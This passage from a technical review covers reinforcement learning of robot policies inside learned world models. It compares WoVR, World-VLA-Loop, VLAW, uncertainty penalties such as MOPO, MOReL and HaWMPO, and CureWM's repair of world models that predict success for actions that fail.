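The revised paper tests six tasks on real robots, with 30 trials each. A Franka Panda arm had to put a banana on a plate, put bread in a toaster and open a drawer. Its average success rate rose from 51.1% (46 of 90 trials) to 80.0% (72 of 90). An AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, had to drop a cube into a box, put a tomato in a box and close the lid, and fold a towel. Its success rate rose from 15.5% (14 of 90) to 28.9% (26 of 90). These results are less favourable than those in the February version, which reported a rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on two Franka tasks.

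None of these results test the retraining. For the real arms, the team trained each world model once, on 120 to 210 attempts per task. To vary the data, they recorded attempts by several versions of the policy, saved at different points during imitation training. They started reinforcement learning from the version that had performed best on the robot. If that version's reported success rate comes from the same trials they used to choose it, the optimiser's curse makes the rate slightly too high, and the real improvement from reinforcement learning could be a little larger than reported.

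Many of the imitation policy's recurring errors became less common after training. On the Franka, the policy had often grasped at the banana several times without getting a firm hold, or opened the gripper too early and dropped the bread. On the Piper, it had carried the cube to the right place but not let go, or kept holding the towel after folding it.

The Piper still failed in 71% of trials, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to noisy measurements of the arm's position and less stable control. The tomato task also remained sensitive to contact and to the shape of the box. To prevent drift, the team calculated the Piper's target position by summing all commanded movements since the start instead of using the noisy measurements. This can go wrong when the arm bumps into something, and the policy must then correct the error from the camera image. A world model that receives only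 images and commands has the same difficulty, because the same command doesn't always produce the same movement on an imprecise arm.

### Longer tasks

In the follow-up *WoVR+* (October 2026), Jiang and colleagues tested these methods on a task that takes about 700 control steps, or 70 seconds. Two arms have to position the base of a box, place a phone in it, turn the lid and pass it from one gripper to the other, and close the box. When the world model started from the beginning of the task, it increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeed in real attempts. When it started from real images at the beginning of each stage, its estimates were closer to the real rates. At least part of the overestimate therefore came from the long stretch of generated video.

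They then trained the policy in several ways. The table shows how many of 20 real trials completed each stage. Every trial started from the beginning of the task.

| Training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 20 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Whole task, reward for each stage | 20 | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Keyframe starts at stage 4 only | 18 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
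| Starts at all stages, mostly early ones | 20 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Starts at all stages equally | 20 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

Training from a single keyframe did no better than training on the whole task. The keyframe was at the last stage, where the imitation policy already succeeded in six of the seven trials that reached it, while most of its failures were at stage 2. The two versions that started at all stages used equally short rollouts and differed only in how often they trained on each stage. The one that trained mostly on early stages completed the last stage in only 4 of 18 attempts, perhaps because training on the other stages disrupted what the policy had learned by imitation. Shorter rollouts reduce the model's errors, but training also has to cover every part of the task.

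This approach needs recorded images from the start of every stage, and a person has to define the stages. But it saves computation. An update took 28 minutes with short rollouts, compared with 121 minutes with whole-task rollouts and a reward for each stage.

The random variation that training adds to a policy's actions can also limit how much the policy improves. On a simulated task with a bottle, Jiang and colleagues first disturbed every action in a chunk independently, which made the arm jitter. After 50 updates, success had risen only from 70.7% to 74.2%. When they applied one disturbance to the whole chunk, success reached 91.8%. They attribute the difference to jitter making the world model's predictions worse, though jitter may also make the attempts themselves less useful.

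### World-VLA-Loop and VLAW

*World-VLA-Loop* (February 2026) also updates the model and the policy in turn, but it gets the reward from an additional output of the video model. This output predicts success from the model's internal features and is trained together with the video model. Training them together also improved the video. Without the additional output, the share of test clips that showed the correct outcome fell from 92%, 90% and 90% on three tasks to 68%, 70% and 80%. Removing the near-successes from the training data lowered the share further, to 60%, 66% and 54%.

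Even an accurate reward can be misleading while the policy is still weak. In a task where a real robot arm places a cup on a plate, the predicted reward was correct for 94% of clips, and the starting policy succeeded in 13.3% of trials. If the 6% error rate applied equally to successes and failures, about 29% of rewarded rollouts would be failures.

After one round of training, real success rose from 13.3% to 36.7% on the cup task and from 26.7% to 40.0% on a task in which the arm pushes a cube into a dustpan. But the policy had also exploited the world model. It settled on poor behaviour such as moving in front of the cube, because the model didn't predict the results of this movement accurately enough. The team added the new policy's attempts to the data and retrained the world model. After a second round, success reached 50.0% and 53.3%. That is only four more successes in 30 trials on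 each task, which could be chance, but the movements also became more precise.

In this second round, policy training restarted from the imitation policy, so bad behavior learned in the first model did not carry over. WoVR instead continues training the improved policy. This keeps the policy's gains, but the policy may first have to unlearn such behavior. Neither paper compares the two approaches.

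*World-VLA-Loop* leaves out the Long suite because its generated video becomes too blurry after about 300 frames. It doesn't use anything like WoVR's keyframe starts, which would reduce the number of frames to generate.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler training method in a similar cycle. The policy makes attempts on a real robot, the world model learns from the successes and failures, and a vision-language model selects imagined rollouts that look successful. The policy then imitates these and the successful real attempts. The vision-language model can still select a false success. Developers can make this less likely by raising the threshold for what counts as a success, but that leaves fewer examples to train on. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and the imagined rollouts accounted for 11.6 of those points. Most of the improvement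 therefore probably came from imitating the robot's real successes, which requires no world model.

### The cost of keeping the model up to date

Every update needs new attempts by the current policy. On LIBERO, 1,000 more attempts only take computing time, but on a real robot each one also takes manual work. An equivalent update for the Franka would need about 100 attempts per task, nearly as many as the 120 that Jiang and colleagues had already collected for each. They skipped such updates in WoVR's experiments on real arms, and also collected no further robot data during training for the six-task experiment in *WoVR+*. The evidence for updates on physical robots therefore comes from *World-VLA-Loop* and from Guo and colleagues.

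Each round of training also takes computing time. In *World-VLA-Loop*, retraining the world model for one task took about four hours on eight H100 processors, and training the policy inside it took another 25 to 35 hours. Each additional round repeats both steps.

It is also unclear how many times the world model needs to be updated. WoVR retrains it once, and the policy then keeps changing while the model stays fixed, so the same mismatch can develop again. Jiang and colleagues give no bound on the remaining error or on how much it could harm the final policy. The theoretical bounds described earlier require the model's largest single-step error, which nobody can measure for a model that generates camera images. A developer can therefore only find out whether another update is needed by running the current policy on the robot and comparing its success rate there with its success rate in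 the model.

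## Penalising uncertain predictions: MOPO, MOReL and HaWMPO

A team that can't run more trials on its robot has to train the policy in the world model it already has. It can still lower the score of actions whose predicted outcomes are likely to be wrong, so that the policy learns to avoid them. Researchers call this pessimism. It has produced walking policies for real legged robots from recorded data alone, but it relies on an estimate of the model's error, and that estimate can be wrong.

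### A penalty on disagreement

Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. No new trial can correct a wrong prediction, so the policy can go on exploiting it until training ends. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the predicted reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s* with

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ *u*(*s*, *a*).

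Here *u* is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets how much it counts.

The estimate usually comes from an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same recordings but started from different random weights. Where the recordings contain many similar examples, the networks make nearly the same predictions. Elsewhere the data constrain them less, so their predictions tend to differ. The penalty has to be larger for wrong predictions, because subtracting the same amount from every prediction would leave the ranking unchanged.

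Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for getting a part into a bin. Three networks each predict the chance of success for four actions. For each action, *u* is the largest difference between any two of the networks' predictions.

| Action | Predictions | Mean | *u* | Real chance | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast grip | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −5.10 |
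| Angled grip | 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −1.20 |
| Slow grip | 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| Wait | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the robot chooses the fast grip, which fails four times out of five. With λ = 1, even the safe slow grip scores higher than the fast one, and the robot chooses the angled grip, which is the best. With λ = 3, it chooses the slow grip over the better angled one, because the networks disagree slightly more about the angled grip. With λ = 20, every grip scores below zero, so the robot does nothing.

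At λ = 1, the penalty corrects the ranking, but the fast grip's score of 0.60 is still three times its real chance of success. Lowering the score to 0.20 would take a λ of about 2.3, and by then the robot would already prefer the slow grip to the angled grip, even though the angled grip is better.

Now suppose that all three networks predict 0.90 for the fast grip, perhaps because every grip in the recordings succeeded. Then *u* is zero, and the score stays at 0.90 for any λ. Raising λ lowers only the other grips' scores. A shared error like this may also have limited the ensemble penalty that Tian and colleagues tried on Wall.

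### Why the penalised value is a lower bound

Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalised value in the model never exceeds its real value if *u* is never smaller than the model's true error. As before, *J*(*A*) is the real value of a policy *A*, and *Ĵ*(*A*) is its value in the model. *J̃*(*A*) is its value in the model with penalised rewards.

The proof moves from reality to the model one step at a time. Suppose that *A* runs in the model for some number of steps and then continues in reality. Making the imagined part one step longer changes only how the next state arises: the model's probabilities determine it instead of the real ones. The effect on the total depends on how much reward *A* would really earn from that state onwards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, this amount lies between 0 and *h*, where *h* = 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon. So if the model puts a share *u* of the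 probability on the wrong next states, the step can raise the value by at most γ*hu*. Adding up all the steps gives

*Ĵ*(*A*) − *J*(*A*) ≤ γ*h* *U*(*A*),

where *U*(*A*) is the average total of *u* over *A*'s imagined rollouts, with later steps discounted like rewards. If λ = γ*h*, the penalty subtracts exactly the right-hand side, so *J̃*(*A*) ≤ *J*(*A*).

For γ = 0.99, this λ is 99, so a prediction that misplaces 1% of the probability receives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. If the error is δ everywhere, the penalties add up to *h*(*h* − 1)δ, which is the older simulation-lemma bound.

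A second guarantee follows. Let *A* now be the policy with the highest penalised value and *B* any other policy. Then

*J*(*A*) ≥ *J̃*(*A*) ≥ *J̃*(*B*) ≥ *J*(*B*) − 2λ*U*(*B*).

The first step is the lower bound, and the second holds because training selected *A* over *B*. The third holds because the model can underestimate *B* by at most λ*U*(*B*), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again.

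The bound for planners by You and colleagues also contained a factor of two, but it used the largest error over all candidates, while this one uses only the estimated error along *B*'s own rollouts. The model can be badly wrong about any other policy as long as *u* is large enough along that policy's rollouts. If *B* is the policy that made the recordings, *U*(*B*) should be small, so the trained policy should do roughly as well as *B* or better. The penalised values can still rank two policies in the wrong order, but they can't overestimate either one.

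### MOPO on simulated bodies

In practice, nobody has a *u* that provably covers the error of a neural network. Yu and colleagues trained seven networks and kept the five that predicted held-out data best. Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and *u* is the largest of the five standard deviations. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, and advise increasing λ where the estimate is too low and decreasing it where the estimate is much too high. They also limited most imagined rollouts to one or five steps, starting from recorded states.

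Two of the tests use recordings from a different task. In one, a simulated cheetah has to jump, although the recordings come from policies trained only to run. In the other, a four-legged "ant" has to run at 30 degrees to the direction rewarded in the recordings. The table compares average returns with different penalties. Two entries are missing because the true error was not available for those recordings.

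| Task | Predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | Ensemble disagreement | True model error | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, recorded task | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,449 ± 115 | 6,984 ± 148 | 6,409 ± 429 |
| Walker, recorded task | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,924 ± 752 | – | 1,421 ± 359 |
| Cheetah, jumping | 4,017 ± 144 | 3,577 ± 461 | 3,819 ± 136 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| Ant, new direction | 2,531 ± 137 | 2,256 ± 288 | – | 19 ± 49 |

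On the cheetah's recorded task, the penalty made the runs more consistent but didn't change the average. The ant learned almost nothing useful without it. The averages make the jumping result look clearer than it is, because the runs without a penalty varied enormously. MBPO, the earlier method that MOPO extends, has no such penalty and averaged 2,971 on the jumping task.

Penalising uncertain predictions can't supply knowledge the model lacks. When Yu and colleagues changed the ant's target direction to 45 degrees, MOPO still scored 2,571, but its score fell to 841 at 60 degrees and −503 at 90 degrees.

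Choosing λ is hard in practice. For most of the benchmark tasks, Yu and colleagues tried values of 1 and 5 for both λ and the rollout length, and reported the combination with the best final performance in the true simulator. A team that has only recorded data can't make that comparison. Ha and Schmidhuber had the same problem with their temperature setting.

### MOReL: ending the imagined rollout

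Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a hard limit instead of a gradual penalty. Four networks *f*₁ to *f*₄ predict the next state, and the disagreement is the largest distance between any two predictions:

disc(*s*, *a*) = max ‖*f*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *f*ⱼ(*s*, *a*)‖.

MOReL trains several models and measures the largest difference between their predictions of the next state. If this difference exceeds a threshold, the imagined rollout moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. If ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the time in HALT is worth −100, the lowest value possible. HALT exists only in imagined rollouts during training, so stopping a real robot would need a separate filter at run time.

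A policy's value in the pessimistic model is only an approximate lower bound on its real value. Let α be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action where the networks' disagreement is below the threshold. If the model has the right starting states, a policy's value in the pessimistic model exceeds its real value by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, this bound is 19.8, where values can range from −100 to 100. A threshold on disagreement doesn't guarantee any particular α, because the four networks can make the same error.

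In the experiments, ordinary training in the learned model often worked at first, but on three of four simulated bodies the policy could quickly get worse after a few hundred updates. With the HALT state, real performance rose almost steadily. The value in the pessimistic model never exceeded the real value by much, as the theory predicts.

Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a hard limit because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. But a large enough hallucinated reward can outweigh a gradual penalty, while HALT cuts off all later rewards.

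Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL on twelve benchmark datasets, compared with 36.6 for MOPO. MOReL scored higher on all eight datasets for two of the three robot bodies, while MOPO scored higher on all four for the third. The methods also use different training algorithms, so we can't tell from these scores which kind of pessimism is better. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a single method can combine both kinds.

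Another option is to make the model itself pessimistic. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* trains the policy to maximise its return while adapting the world model to minimise that return.

### Walking policies from recorded data

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses this kind of penalty to train policies for two full-sized robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Its world model, RWM-U, predicts body measurements instead of images. For ANYmal D, these are 45 numbers, including the body's velocity and the angle, speed and torque of each joint.

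A recurrent network reads the last 32 time steps, and five output layers, called heads, each predict the next measurements. The mean of their predictions is used as the model's prediction, and their disagreement is used as *u*. Imagined rollouts last 100 steps, or two seconds, much longer than most of MOPO's. The team, at ETH Zurich, argues on the project page that learning to walk requires long rollouts, and that without the uncertainty penalty the policy would learn to exploit the errors that build up in them.

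Changing λ affected the two robots much as it did in the example with the grips. With λ = 0.2, the policies earned high rewards in imagination, but the real robots walked unsteadily and often collided with things. With λ = 1.0, they walked stably. With λ = 2.0, they stood still or made only small movements. In the training experiments, 0.5 was also too small, so the usable range spans less than a factor of four. Li and colleagues found this range by testing trained policies outside the world model.

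They also varied the mix of simulated and real recordings while keeping the total at one million transitions. The table gives normalised performance on the real ANYmal D.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| Trained on 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Trained on 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Trained on 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
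| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Trained by trial and error in a conventional simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

Trained only on simulated recordings, the new policy slightly outperformed the policy that had collected the data. With some real data added, it reached 0.91, compared with 0.88 for the conventional method, but the ranges overlap, so the two may perform equally well.

More real data then made the policy much worse. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contain few risky movements or failures, so the model can't learn what those look like. The recordings also lack labels for contact with the ground, which help the model learn. The data for PlayWorld's demonstration model similarly lacked failures. The uncertainty penalty was active in all four mixtures, so it didn't make up for the missing data.

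### How well disagreement measures error

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) independently tested whether the disagreement in RWM-U measures its error, by comparing the released model's predictions with ten recorded episodes of simulated walking. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect match, but it was far too small. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of the true values would lie within that distance of the prediction, but only 4.6% did.

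Part of the reason is that the five heads share the network that processes the input. If that network loses or distorts information, all five heads make the same error. The software also feeds the mean of the five predictions back to every head, so their predictions can't drift apart as errors build up. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

MOPO's proof only requires *u* to cover the new error at each step, so the low coverage at 100 steps doesn't by itself contradict it. But even after a single step, the error was larger than the disagreement implied. A larger λ can correct a *u* that is too small, which may partly explain why the robots walked, but only if *u* is too small by the same factor throughout the rollout.

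MOPO would use the standard deviations that the heads predict, but these are no better here. The released training code favours the smallest possible standard deviation whatever the real error, so these values shrink towards zero.

Singh trained no policies in that study but did in a second, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), and ran them in a separate physics simulator. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from that simulator, and all 18 then predicted its physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk, though policies trained in the original had walked. Lower prediction error therefore didn't make a model safer to train in, although this evidence covers only one gait of one simulated robot.

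Singh also describes a weakness in the separate network that predicts whether the robot has fallen. This network learns only from recorded states, never from the world model's predictions. The disagreement between the five heads doesn't measure its errors, so a policy could benefit from a fall that the network misses and receive no penalty.

### Seeking uncertainty in order to reduce it

If the agent can still collect data, uncertain predictions also show where new data would help most. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses ensemble disagreement for both purposes. It defines the knowledge boundary as the edge of the region where a world model's predictions are reliable.

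Their agent receives a bonus for disagreement, so its reward is *r* + *wu*, with a positive weight *w*, whereas MOPO subtracts its uncertainty term. The agent visits the uncertain states, and the model learns from what happens there. With fixed recordings, the same bonus would encourage the agent to exploit the model's errors.

A filter then removes the least reliable imagined rollouts before the policy learns from them. Disagreement normally grows as a rollout gets longer, so the filter keeps a separate running mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ for each step *t*. It flags a state if

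*u*ₜ > μₜ + βσₜ,

and it discards the whole rollout if the share of flagged states reaches a set limit. A brief rise in uncertainty therefore doesn't disqualify a rollout.

If training moves nearly all the rollouts into regions where the model is unreliable, the running mean used for the threshold rises too, and the filter may flag few of them. MOReL's fixed threshold avoids this problem.

In a simulated driving task, the method earned an average reward of 476 after 100,000 training steps, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the system it extends. The car also drove further, 502 metres compared with 391. But its crash intensity was about a quarter higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, so the higher reward didn't mean safer driving. Liu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

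### HaWMPO: a learned hallucination score

An ensemble is practical when each network is small, but HaWMPO uses the same kind of large video model as WoVR, and training several copies would multiply the compute required. Chen and colleagues instead trained one additional network to estimate how unreliable a generated clip is. It takes eight generated frames, the actions that produced them, the current image and the first image of the rollout, and outputs a hallucination score *H* between 0 and 1.

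To create training examples, they had the video model generate clips for recorded actions and compared these with the real recordings. Each example's target score combines four measures:

- the similarity of image features computed by DINOv3, an existing image encoder
- the agreement in depth, meaning how far away things appear
- the agreement in motion, tracked from frame to frame
- the image quality of the generated clip, rated by a program called MUSIQ

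Each measure was rescaled so that 1 is best, and the average was subtracted from 1. The comparison requires real frames, but the trained network can score imagined rollouts without them.

During policy training, the score reduces the reward *R* for each chunk of actions:

*R̂* = (1 − α*H*) *R*.

Unlike MOPO's subtraction, this changes only nonzero rewards, so it mainly affects apparent successes. Suppose two of eight rollouts really succeed with *H* = 0.1, one falsely appears to succeed with *H* = 0.8, and the other five get zero reward. With α = 0.3, the three nonzero rewards become 0.97, 0.97 and 0.76. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so it reinforces the false success about two thirds as strongly as the real ones. With α = 1, the rewards become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The false success is now below the average of 0.25, so training slightly discourages it.

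However, the scaling has no effect if the false success is the only success in the group. HaWMPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Reducing the only nonzero reward from 1 to 0.76 reduces the standard deviation by the same proportion, so the advantage stays at about 2.47. A false success also does the most damage in this case, as explained in the section on WoVR.

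### Results on LIBERO

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three LIBERO suites. Every method used a world model that stayed fixed during 200 steps of policy training, so WoVR ran without its usual world-model retraining. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Suite | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR without retraining | HaWMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
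| Object | 36.3 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Average | 48.7 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

HaWMPO raised the average by 15 points. WoVR without retraining, which is essentially the same system without the score, raised it by about 12. Adding the score contributed 2.8 points on average, improving results on Spatial by eight points but lowering them on Goal by 2.4.

Only the Object suite's results over time fit the idea that the score limits exploitation. Without the score, success on Object rose to 54.2% after 120 training steps and then fell to 49.6% after 200. With the score, it stayed between 52% and 53%. On the other two suites, success kept rising with or without the score.

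The best α depended on the suite. A value of 0.3 worked best on Spatial and Object, and 0.1 improved the policy most slowly on all three suites. On Goal, a value of 1 raised success to 66.2%, compared with 64.0% without the score. Chen and colleagues suggest that hallucinations build up more on Goal. They write in one place that they chose α separately for each suite, but the 61.6% they report for Goal is the result for 0.3. As with λ, the best value became clear only after testing the trained policies outside the world model.

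### Testing the scorer on labelled clips

Chen and colleagues also tested the scorer on 50 clips from LIBERO, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. Its AUROC was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.99. Depth, motion and DINOv3 features each reached about 0.9 on their own, but using them requires the real future frames.

Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than chance, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the accurate ones. It still makes up a quarter of the target score, despite advice in the paper's appendix against using it to judge hallucinations. The scorer may therefore work despite this measure, and leaving it out might improve the results.

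The test is weaker evidence of how the scorer performs during policy training. Training favours actions that earn a high reward, so it also favours clips to which the scorer wrongly assigns a low *H*. The scorer stays fixed while the policy changes, and the policy can come to exploit the scorer's errors as well as the video model's. A test on fifty labelled clips can't measure how often this happens.

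### Trials on a real robot

Each policy attempted two tasks 20 times on a G1 robot: putting a tissue into a box and placing headphones on a stand.

| Policy | Tissue | Headphones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 67.5% |
| WoVR | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 72.5% |
| HaWMPO | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 80.0% |

HaWMPO succeeded 17 times with the tissue and WoVR 16 times, a difference too small to show that HaWMPO is better. Two policies with the same true success rate would differ by at least one success in about five out of six such comparisons. Even HaWMPO's improvement over the imitation policy, from 27 to 32 successes in 40 trials, is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. If the true success rates of HaWMPO and WoVR were 80% and 72.5%, a test would need roughly 500 trials of each policy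 to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

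## CureWM: world models that predict success for failing actions

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of a doubtful prediction but doesn't change the prediction. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces CureWM, a method meant to correct the predictions. CureWM alters successful demonstrations, executes each altered version to check whether it still succeeds, and fine-tunes an existing world model on the results. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the share of failing actions that the model scored as successes fell from 80% to 30%. The robot's own success rate did not rise, and nobody has tested whether a repaired model can withstand a planner that optimises against it.

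### Two different faults

An optimistic model predicts success for actions that fail. A failure-insensitive model predicts similar outcomes for good and bad actions in the same situation. For example, a model might score a good grasp and a bad one from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as predicted success. A model that gives both grasps 0.9 is optimistic and insensitive, while one that gives both 0.1 is insensitive but not optimistic. A model that gives the good grasp 0.9 and the bad one 0.6 is still optimistic about the bad grasp, but a planner that uses it will choose the good one.

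Xu and colleagues therefore measure several things. Optimism is the share of failing action sequences with a value above 0.5, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful sequences with a value of 0.5 or less. They also report the AUROC of the values and the value gap, which is the average of

*V*(*x*, *a*⁺) − *V*(*x*, *a*⁻),

where *V* is the predicted value, *x* is the situation, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are a successful and a failing sequence that start from it.

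Models trained on demonstrations can ignore the action, and this costs them nothing if the recordings contain only one action for each situation. Now suppose that the recordings contain the same situation twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with one that fails. A model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, *p*. Its logistic loss on the pair, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, is

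−ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*).

This loss is smallest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero, so training on such pairs favors using the action. The argument applies to a simplified predictor of success and failure, and doesn't prove that any particular video model ignores its actions.

### MiraBench

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) had already reported widespread optimism. The benchmark alters a successful action sequence in one of six ways: the arm overshoots the object, the gripper opens early while carrying it, the arm shakes during contact, the grip is too weak, the gripper releases the object in mid-transport, or the wrist tilts during the grasp. The world model then generates one video for the original actions and another for the altered ones.

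CureWM tested 12 model configurations. DreamDojo, a robot world model with 2 billion parameters, scored 48.7 out of 100 for preserving failures. Further training on mostly successful recordings of a humanoid raised its score for completing normal tasks from 14 to 92, but lowered its failure-preservation score to 23.1. A larger version, with 14 billion parameters, scored only 12.8 for preserving failures, both before and after that training.

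These scores have two weaknesses. First, Yang and colleagues assumed that every altered sequence fails and did not execute any of them, so a model that correctly predicts a success despite the alteration loses points. When Xu and colleagues executed the same six kinds of alteration on the Goal suite, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded, though they used a different robot and often milder changes. Second, the automated judge checks only whether the two videos look alike near the end, so a model that generates unstable video can score well by accident. Wan2.1, a general video model, has the best failure score, 87.2, but people in a pilot study rated only 6.9% of its videos as physically plausible.

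### Cosmos Policy's predicted values

Most of the CureWM experiments use Cosmos Policy, a world action model from NVIDIA and Stanford University that also estimates how well a task will go. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) adapts a video model with 2 billion parameters without changing its architecture. The video model generates a sequence of compressed frames. The researchers inserted extra frames into this sequence and filled them with repeated copies of the robot's joint positions, the next actions and a value for how well the task will go. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the same network generates actions, future images and a value.

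The value predicts eventual success, discounted for delay. The training target is γ^*n* for an attempt that succeeds *n* steps later and 0 for an attempt that fails.

The model succeeded in 98.5% of attempts on LIBERO when used only as a policy. It can also plan by proposing several action chunks, predicting the result of each and executing the one with the highest predicted value. To make planning more reliable, the team generated three futures for each candidate chunk and five value estimates for each future. Planning took about five seconds per chunk.

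The team considered demonstrations insufficient for planning. In one example, a model trained only on demonstrations did not predict that the gripper would lose hold of a plastic bag's slider. After the team fine-tuned the model on 648 real attempts, including failures, planning with it raised the average score on two difficult two-armed tasks by 12.5 points over the policy alone.

Xu and colleagues tested the released LIBERO version, without such fine-tuning. They gave the model the image from just before the original and altered actions diverge, along with the instruction and one of the two action chunks, and then repeated this with the other chunk. On Goal, 79% of 484 failing sequences received a value above 0.5. The average value was 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for their successful counterparts, and the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. Only about 70% of the altered sequences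 that succeeded received a value above 0.5, so the model predicted success less often for them than for the failing sequences.

In the released version for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, the predicted value also barely depends on the actions. When Xu and colleagues froze the actions, reversed their order or opened both grippers, the average predicted value changed by less than 0.01 each time. They didn't execute the altered actions, so this test doesn't show whether those actions would have failed.

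Models can be similarly insensitive to changes in the scene. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) moved or resized objects so that a policy's success rate changed sharply, and 95.2% of the responses from seven world models understated the change.

### Repairing the model

CureWM creates failures that differ from successes only after a known moment. It takes a successful demonstration and alters the actions from a chosen moment onwards in one of MiraBench's six ways, at several levels of severity. The simulator or the real robot then executes each version. For example, the robot may still hold the object with a slightly weaker grip but drop it with a much weaker one.

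For Goal, 27 demonstrations produced 822 training records: 242 failures and 580 survivors (altered sequences that still succeeded). Xu and colleagues gave failures a value of 0 and kept the usual discounted value for survivors. They then fine-tuned the whole network on these records together with the official training data, keeping the original architecture and training objective.

The model learns from survivors how much variation a task tolerates. In one test, Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 records as failures. The resulting model's optimism on failures used in training fell to 10%, compared with 17% for CureWM, but its average value for successful actions also collapsed, to 0.147. On new failures, its optimism was 58%, compared with 30% for CureWM. Checking only optimism on the training data would have made this model look better than CureWM, but it had mostly learned to give low values.

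The main comparison is with a control model given the same amount of fine-tuning on the official data alone. The altered demonstrations used for training came only from Goal. All figures except AUROC are percentages, and the last column is the robot's success rate over 500 attempts.

| Suite | Model | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Control | 79.6 | 0.495 | 31.0 | 96.4 |
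| Goal | CureWM | 30.2 | 0.743 | 38.0 | 94.8 |
| Spatial | Control | 64.0 | 0.522 | 36.3 | 95.6 |
| Spatial | CureWM | 47.7 | 0.629 | 35.0 | 96.2 |
| Object | Control | 53.9 | 0.466 | 57.4 | 99.0 |
| Object | CureWM | 37.4 | 0.587 | 59.4 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO-10 | Control | 2.5 | 0.483 | 99.1 | 96.2 |
| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5 | 0.493 | 99.4 | 95.4 |

On Goal, the repair improved discrimination, but the model also rejected more successful actions. Part of the benefit carried over to Spatial and Object. The 30% is the best result of four training runs; the worst was 43% and the average was 38%. Of the 484 test failures, 431 came from demonstrations that appear unaltered in the official data. On the other 53, optimism fell from 28% to 11%, but these came from only three demonstrations, too few to show how well the repair works on unfamiliar ones.

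Results also differed widely between kinds of failure. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases and from 0.41 to 0.72 for tilted wrists, but hardly changed for the other three kinds. False alarms for tilted wrists also rose, from 35% to 68%. When Xu and colleagues left tilted wrists out of the altered training data, optimism about them rose from 58% to 70% in one group of failures and fell only from 83% to 75% in another. A model repaired for some kinds of failure may therefore not recognise others.

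### Caution without discrimination

On LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, the model's optimism is 2.5%, by far the lowest in the table. But the model also gives low values to more than 99% of the actions that succeed, and its AUROC is close to chance. Ranking the models by optimism alone would put this one first, even though its values carry almost no information about which actions work.

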